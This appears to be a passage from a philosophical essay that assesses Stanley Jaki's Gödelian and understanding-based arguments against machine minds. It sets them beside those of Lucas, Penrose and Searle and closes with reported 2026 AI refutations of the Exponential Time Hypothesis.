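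Feferman found many technical errors in Penrose's 1994 book. For instance, Penrose blurs the distinction between consistency and a stronger condition, and he falsely claims that a consistent system always stays consistent when its own consistency statement is added. Feferman thought that correcting these errors would not change Penrose's case. The gap is in the step from the claim that mathematicians don't use a knowably sound algorithm to the claim that they don't use an algorithm at all.

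### Penrose's second argument

The 1994 book also contains a better argument, which Chalmers extracted from an imaginary dialogue with a robot. It doesn't require anyone to see that an algorithm is sound by inspecting it. Suppose a mathematician, Ann, knows that a formal system F captures her reasoning.

1. Ann knows that her reasoning is sound, so she knows that F is sound.
2. Let F′ be F together with the statement that F captures her reasoning. This statement is true, so F′ is sound as well, and she knows it.
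3. She therefore knows that G(F′) is true.
4. But F′ now captures everything she can work out, and F′ can't prove G(F′).

This is a contradiction, so Ann cannot know that F captures her reasoning. F might still capture it without her knowing. Chalmers nevertheless thought the conclusion threatened artificial intelligence, because it would mean that we could never discover by experiment which system we are.

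He came to think that the first step is at fault, because the assumption that Ann knows she is sound leads to a contradiction even if she is not a formal system. Suppose she is certain that she never believes a contradiction. Gödel's diagonal construction gives us a sentence G that is equivalent to "Ann does not believe G". If she believed G, she would also believe that she believes it and, from the equivalence, that she doesn't. She is certain that she never believes such a contradiction, so she concludes that she doesn't believe G. That conclusion is equivalent to G, so she now believes G, and therefore a contradiction. The proof uses only ordinary assumptions about her ability to reason about her own beliefs, and none about whether a machine could reproduce them.

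McCullough, who suggested this line of thought to Chalmers, makes the point with a thought experiment in *Can Humans Escape Gödel?* (1995). Probes in a woman's brain detect her answer to a question and light a lamp marked "yes" or one marked "no". The experimenter asks her whether the "no" lamp will light. If she believes that it will, only the "yes" lamp lights, and she is wrong. If she believes that it won't, the "no" lamp lights, and she is wrong again. So if all her beliefs are true, she has no belief on the matter, and the "no" lamp stays dark. But if she is certain that all her beliefs are true, she can reason her way to "no", and then she is mistaken, and thinking harder would not help her.

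McCullough concludes that Penrose's reasoning, if it worked, would rule out every mathematical theory of the mind, including one with non-computable laws. That would suit Jaki much better than Penrose, who wants a scientific theory of the mind.

Penrose's second argument also requires applying the concepts of truth and provability to sentences that are themselves about truth and provability, where paradoxes like the liar arise. Shapiro, in *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose’s new argument*, finds that Penrose's premises are inconsistent if he does not restrict how these concepts apply to such sentences. Gödel had hoped that a solution to these paradoxes would bring a proof that the mind is not a machine. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, tests this in a formal system designed to handle them. In that system he can prove Gödel's either/or, but Penrose's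 argument is invalid, and neither alternative can be proved or refuted. *Penrose New Argument and Paradox* presents another theory in which Penrose's strategy succeeds, but only by exploiting a feature the paper calls pathological, so it concludes that the argument is implausible.

### Jaki beside Lucas and Penrose

| | Jaki | Lucas | Penrose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem used | Gödel's second theorem | Gödel's first theorem | Turing's version of the first theorem |
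| What the mind is said to do | Go outside a set of laws to prove it consistent | See that the Gödel sentence of any consistent machine on offer is true | Find mathematical truths that no knowably sound algorithm yields |
| Conclusion | Machines cannot explain the mind | No machine is an adequate model of a mind | Mathematical understanding is not computable |
| View of mind | Dualism, with mind and body closely united | Two kinds of explanation, one for nature and one for rational action | Part of nature, under non-computable physical laws |

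Putnam's objection applies to Jaki's argument despite his choice of theorem. Lucas needs the machine's consistency as a premise before he can assert G(T), and he tries to get it from the mechanist. Jaki instead says that the mind can find a proof of it. If this were true of every consistent machine, Lucas would have his missing premise. So Jaki assumes an ability that Lucas's critics say nobody has shown people to have.

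Penrose differs from both in his alternative to the machine. He thinks the brain obeys physical laws, so if thought is not computable, those laws cannot be computable either. He looks for such laws in a future theory of quantum gravity, and thinks they would act in the brain through microtubules, tiny structures inside cells. Chalmers replies that it is no easier to see why quantum processes in microtubules should give rise to consciousness than why computation should. Lucas treats the problems of mind and quantum physics separately, and jokes that he is only a "one-and-a-halfist" about substances.

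The idea is older than Lucas's, Penrose's and Jaki's arguments. Krajewski traces it to the logician Emil Post, who wrote in 1941 that once someone has built a machine for proving theorems, we could prove a theorem that it doesn't. Post also saw that it doesn't follow that man is not a machine. He thought it follows at most that man cannot construct a machine that does all the thinking he can.

Jaki's book appeared eight years after Lucas's paper and twenty years before Penrose's first book on the subject, but the dates don't show that any of them borrowed from another. Jaki knew of the debate by 1969, when he summarised it. In his late essay on Gödel and physics, he discusses Penrose without mentioning Lucas, and doesn't suggest that he influenced Penrose. Krajewski's history of the argument leaves Jaki out, and when Lucas listed its proponents in 1996, he named only Gödel, Penrose and himself.

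Jaki complained that *The Emperor's New Mind* spends three pages on Gödel's theorem and speculates at length about an unknown quantum theory, without noticing that the theorem bears on physics. The complaint is fair only as a remark about final theories, since Penrose's whole programme is to draw a conclusion about physics from Gödel. But Jaki's point would still apply to the kind of theory Penrose wants. Physicists could still write down its laws as a list of axioms, and a machine could check proofs from those axioms even if no machine could calculate what the laws predict. Gödel's second theorem would then apply to the new physics as it does to the old.

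## Jaki's doubts about the Gödelian argument and his case from understanding

In his 1972 paper, Jaki concludes from Gödel's second theorem that nobody can explain man by machines, then immediately warns readers about the popular Gödelian argument, an "often heard interpretation" of the theorem. According to that argument, the mind is still superior because it can formulate Gödel's theorem and a machine can't. Jaki objects that anyone who argues this way has admitted that machines already do many other things that minds do, such as adding, extracting square roots and even proving some theorems of geometry. He calls this the "worst fallacy" in the modern discussion of computers and minds.

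Jaki's own argument seems open to the same objection. It depends on one ability that minds supposedly have and machines lack, the ability to go outside a set of laws and prove it consistent. He might answer that he granted that machines do arithmetic only for the sake of argument. He brings in Gödel only after supposing that physicalists have succeeded everywhere else, and he withdraws that concession in the next paragraph. But the argument has to persuade people who don't share his view of the mind, and by 1988 he doubted that it did.

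In the 1988 essay, Jaki repeats that a machine cannot go outside itself for a proof of its consistency, but adds that only people "overawed by mathematics or formalization" find a crucial argument against artificial intelligence in Gödel's theorems. "Severed from sound epistemology", he writes, the argument "does not amount to much". By sound epistemology he means a realism, taken from Aristotle and Aquinas, on which the mind must grasp real things before it can formalise some aspects of them. Anyone who accepts this realism already has Jaki's reason for denying that machines think, without needing Gödel's theorems.

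The philosopher Edward Feser, who works in the same tradition, has a different doubt about formal proofs. In *Gödel and the mechanization of thought* (2018), he tentatively suggests that we couldn't formally prove that nobody can formalise all human thought without first formalising all of it to talk about it. If so, no such proof is possible. But a proof might need only a few properties of human thought, if these were enough to contradict the assumption that a machine could match it. Koellner's formal system for Gödel's either/or has just four basic principles about what an ideal mind can prove, and it is enough to show that such a mind can't know which machine it is. Like Jaki, Feser expects more from philosophical arguments.

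### What Gödel granted to machines

Jaki gives Gödel himself as an example of the harm done by bad epistemology. Jaki says that in the 1951 lecture Gödel "granted to computers the ability to know" and withheld only mathematical certainty from them. In a note, Jaki adds that the only difference Gödel saw between such a machine and human intelligence was that the machine could not prove its intuition.

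This misreads Gödel. Koellner's *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* quotes the lecture, where Gödel says that a finite rule might produce all the axioms that people find evident, but that "we with our human understanding could certainly never know it to be such". So we could not prove that the machine equals mathematical intuition. Gödel does not say that the machine lacks a certainty that people have. If such a machine existed, he goes on, the human mind would be equivalent, in pure mathematics, to a finite machine that cannot completely understand its own functioning, so mind and machine would have the same limitation.

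Gödel also granted less than Jaki suggests. He was describing a possibility that his theorems leave open, and he called it "highly unlikely for other reasons" in a remark recorded by the logician Hao Wang. The equivalence he had in mind was that a machine could produce the same theorems as people. It could do this without knowing anything, so Gödel had not conceded the point that mattered most to Jaki.

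### Gutters and adding machines

Jaki's alternative is to deny that machines do even simple arithmetic. In 1972 he wrote that they no more add than a gutter does when it collects millions of raindrops. A computer, in his view, only collects electrical impulses and channels them along "strictly predetermined routes". It takes a mind to find meaning in each step, so the output is a sum only because somebody can read it as one. In 1988 he made much the same argument about expert systems, programs that apply specialists' knowledge to a narrow field. He would have called them "complex data channels", and thought them no more expert than gutters and canals are in hydrodynamics.

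An adding machine does differ from a gutter. If seven drops and then five more fall into a gutter, some water comes out at the other end. The designer of an adding machine has arranged its wheels so that the dials show the numeral for the sum of any two numbers within the machine's range, whether or not anyone is looking.

Jaki could reply that this counts as adding only because people take the dials to stand for numbers. An argument by the philosopher Saul Kripke, which Feser considers compelling, would give him some support. Any adding machine has a largest number it can handle. Suppose "quaddition" is an operation that gives the ordinary sum up to that size and gives 5 for anything larger. Everything the machine ever does fits quaddition as well as it fits addition. If the machine is nonetheless adding, this seems to be because its makers and users mean it to add.

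But when Kripke published the puzzle in 1982, he posed it about people. A person has also done only finitely many sums, and would die before finishing a long enough one. If behaviour and physical make-up don't determine which operation a machine performs, they don't determine which one a person means either. A dualist can answer that we plainly do mean addition, so there must be more to us than behaviour and physical make-up. Others take the puzzle to show that meaning depends on the shared practice of a community, and it is not obvious that a machine could never take part in one.

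### Words and universals

The gutter comparison illustrates Jaki's view that machines don't understand, but it gives no reason why they couldn't. In the 1988 essay Jaki gives what he calls the "fundamental and only ground" for denying that a machine can know even a single word. The argument goes roughly as follows.

1. Every noun, verb and adjective expresses a universal, something that many particular things can share. "Bench", for instance, applies to any bench whatever.
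2. To understand a word is to grasp the universal in particular things.
3. A machine is made of particular parts, and everything that happens in it is a particular event.
4. Nothing made only of particular parts and events can grasp a universal.
5. So no machine understands even one word.

Jaki says that if we grant that a computer understands one word, we cannot deny that it could understand all of them.

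The argument depends mainly on step 4, and Jaki gives little support for it. A brain is also made of particular cells, in which particular events happen. Jaki would agree, and would conclude that understanding is not a bodily process, although he held that the mind depends on the body for everything it does. But a physicalist who thinks that brains understand words will reject step 4.

Thoughts themselves also raise a difficulty for Jaki's argument. The thought that benches are uncomfortable is a particular event, occurring in one person at one time, yet it is about benches in general. So a particular thing can have a general meaning. Jaki could say that thoughts can do this because they are immaterial, but then he would be relying on dualism to defend an argument that was supposed to support it.

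The philosopher John Searle's better-known argument, in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), needs no theory of universals. Searle imagines himself locked in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He matches the shapes of the symbols as the book directs and passes out answers as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, so Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding.

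The Chinese room is a better example than the gutter because its output could be mistaken for a conversation, and because we can imagine being the man inside. The usual objection is that the man is only part of a system that includes the rule book and his notes, and that the whole system understands Chinese. The same objection applies to Jaki's argument. Even if no single impulse in a computer understands what "bench" means, the whole computer still might.

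Searle replied that the man could memorise the book and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese. Defenders of the objection answer that the memorised program might produce an understanding separate from the man's own. Neither they nor Searle have shown whether it would.

In any case, Searle's conclusion would not establish Jaki's. Searle thinks brains produce understanding through their biology. If he is right, a physical thing can understand, and step 4 is false.

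Jaki comes close to admitting that he assumes his conclusion. He calls understanding "a primary datum", which nobody can explain in terms of anything else. He also says that a proof will convince only an opponent who already accepts our grasp of reality as the ground of all proof. Jaki can reasonably start from the fact that people understand things, since we could hardly argue about anything otherwise. But even if we can't define understanding in simpler terms, that doesn't settle which things have it. Jaki also needs the premise that no machine could have it, which he doesn't prove.

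### Replies to Hofstadter and Bube

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter defended the view that flexible thinking can arise from rigid lower-level rules. In the annotated bibliography, he calls Jaki's book a polemic "whose every page exudes contempt" for the computational approach to the mind, but adds that its points are interesting to ponder (Hofstadter 1979, *Bibliography*).

Jaki complained in 1988 that Hofstadter had considered none of the book's arguments and had not even mentioned its four main themes, which the preface to his edition listed. Hofstadter's entry on the book is only two sentences long, but it does comment on the tone without answering the arguments. Jaki also accused Hofstadter of contradicting himself by urging readers to savour the apparent contradiction between the formal and the informal, which Jaki considered a "most non-mechanical activity". Jaki's objection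 begs the question, because Hofstadter's thesis was that a system built on formal rules could do such things.

Richard Bube's comment on the 1972 paper is more of a challenge, because Bube agreed with Jaki that the soul is real. Jaki had considered only strict dualism and materialism, and Bube placed two other views between them. One compares soul and body to a pianist and a piano, which must work together to produce music. The other, Bube's own, is that the soul emerges from the body, much as life emerges from parts that are not alive.

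Jaki (1972), in *No Other Options*, replied that the two intermediate views reduce to the others. He took the pianist and piano to be Descartes's mechanical distortion of strict dualism. Against emergence, he argued that if the "I" is a product of bodily development, it stops existing when the body breaks down after death, as materialists believe. Bube had suggested that God keeps a person's identity in mind until the resurrection, but Jaki asked how even God could retain something that no longer exists, except as a mere possibility. Jaki also recalled that Herbert Feigl, a leading logical positivist, once told him he could see no difference between himself and Christians who defended immortality without strict dualism.

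This reply concerns life after death. It may trouble a Christian who believes that the soul survives between death and resurrection, but it doesn't show that emergence and materialism are the same view of living people. A mind could depend on the body to exist and still be something physics can't fully explain. Someone could therefore accept both Jaki's criticism of computers and Bube's view of the soul.

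### Slide rules and the proofs of 2026

In the first of the 1988 essay's ten guidelines for arguing about artificial intelligence, Jaki tells readers not to insist unnecessarily on how hard it is to formalise ordinary speech. He had just spent several pages on that difficulty, asking how long a seat must be to count as a bench, listing eight unrelated meanings of "bit", and noting that a comma turns "God save the Queen" into a cry of desperation. But he didn't want to rest the defence of the mind on such cases. Theologians had made that mistake when they used gaps in science as evidence for God, and he expected formalisation to "proceed by leaps and bounds".

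Jaki didn't fully follow his own advice. His third guideline recommends quoting computer experts scornful of the field, such as Herbert Grosch, who told a conference in 1984 that the emperor of artificial intelligence was naked from the ankles up. Jaki valued such remarks for their psychological effect, but they have dated, as one would expect from his first guideline.

The second guideline is to concede nothing on understanding. Jaki criticises people who grant computers knowledge but deny them purpose, and people who grant them modest discoveries but no real breakthroughs. He says a computer discovers no more than a slide rule or an abacus does. He discusses BACON, a program that its makers credited with rediscovering Ohm's law and Kepler's third law of planetary motion. He says anyone who follows the steps of its programming can see that these results were inevitable.

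In October 2026, an AI system at OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as Lance Fortnow (October 2026) recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Many results in theoretical computer science had assumed the hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true or false for each of n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the variables. There are 2ⁿ possible choices. The hypothesis said that for some constant c greater than zero, no algorithm can solve every case in fewer than about 2^(cn) steps. OpenAI's refutation included a proof checked in Lean, a proof-checking program, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic's own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), gives an algorithm that takes fewer than 2^(cn) steps for every such c, once n is large enough. Anthropic says an internal Claude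 model found the core of the algorithm with no human input.

These results bear out Jaki's expectation of rapid progress and support his warning about breakthroughs. Anyone who had defended the mind by saying computers could make only modest discoveries would now have lost the argument.

His comparison with the slide rule looks much weaker. The user of a slide rule chooses a calculation and carries it out by a method the maker already understood, whereas in Anthropic's case the model found the method. The model's program and inputs may have made the result inevitable, but every theorem follows inevitably from its axioms, and we still say that mathematicians discover theorems.

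Jaki could insist that nobody discovers anything without understanding it. On that definition, if the model understood nothing, the discovery happened when a person first understood the algorithm. He could add, following a remark he quotes from the mathematician Hermann Weyl, that even in formal mathematics someone has to understand instructions in words for handling the symbols. Someone does have to understand what the formal statement in Lean means to know that it is about 3-SAT. But we can't infer from this whether the model understood it too. If Jaki defines discovery this way, his claim about slide rules follows from his view that machines don't understand, and gives no independent support for that view.

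It also leaves him close to a position he had criticised. Turing had challenged his opponents to specify something that people can do and computers can't, expecting that a computer could then be programmed to do it. The philosopher Karl Popper advised against taking up the challenge, and Jaki called this a refusal to meet one's opponent head-on. But if even a proof that no person had found doesn't count as evidence of understanding, Jaki can't name any performance that would count, so he can't take up Turing's challenge either.
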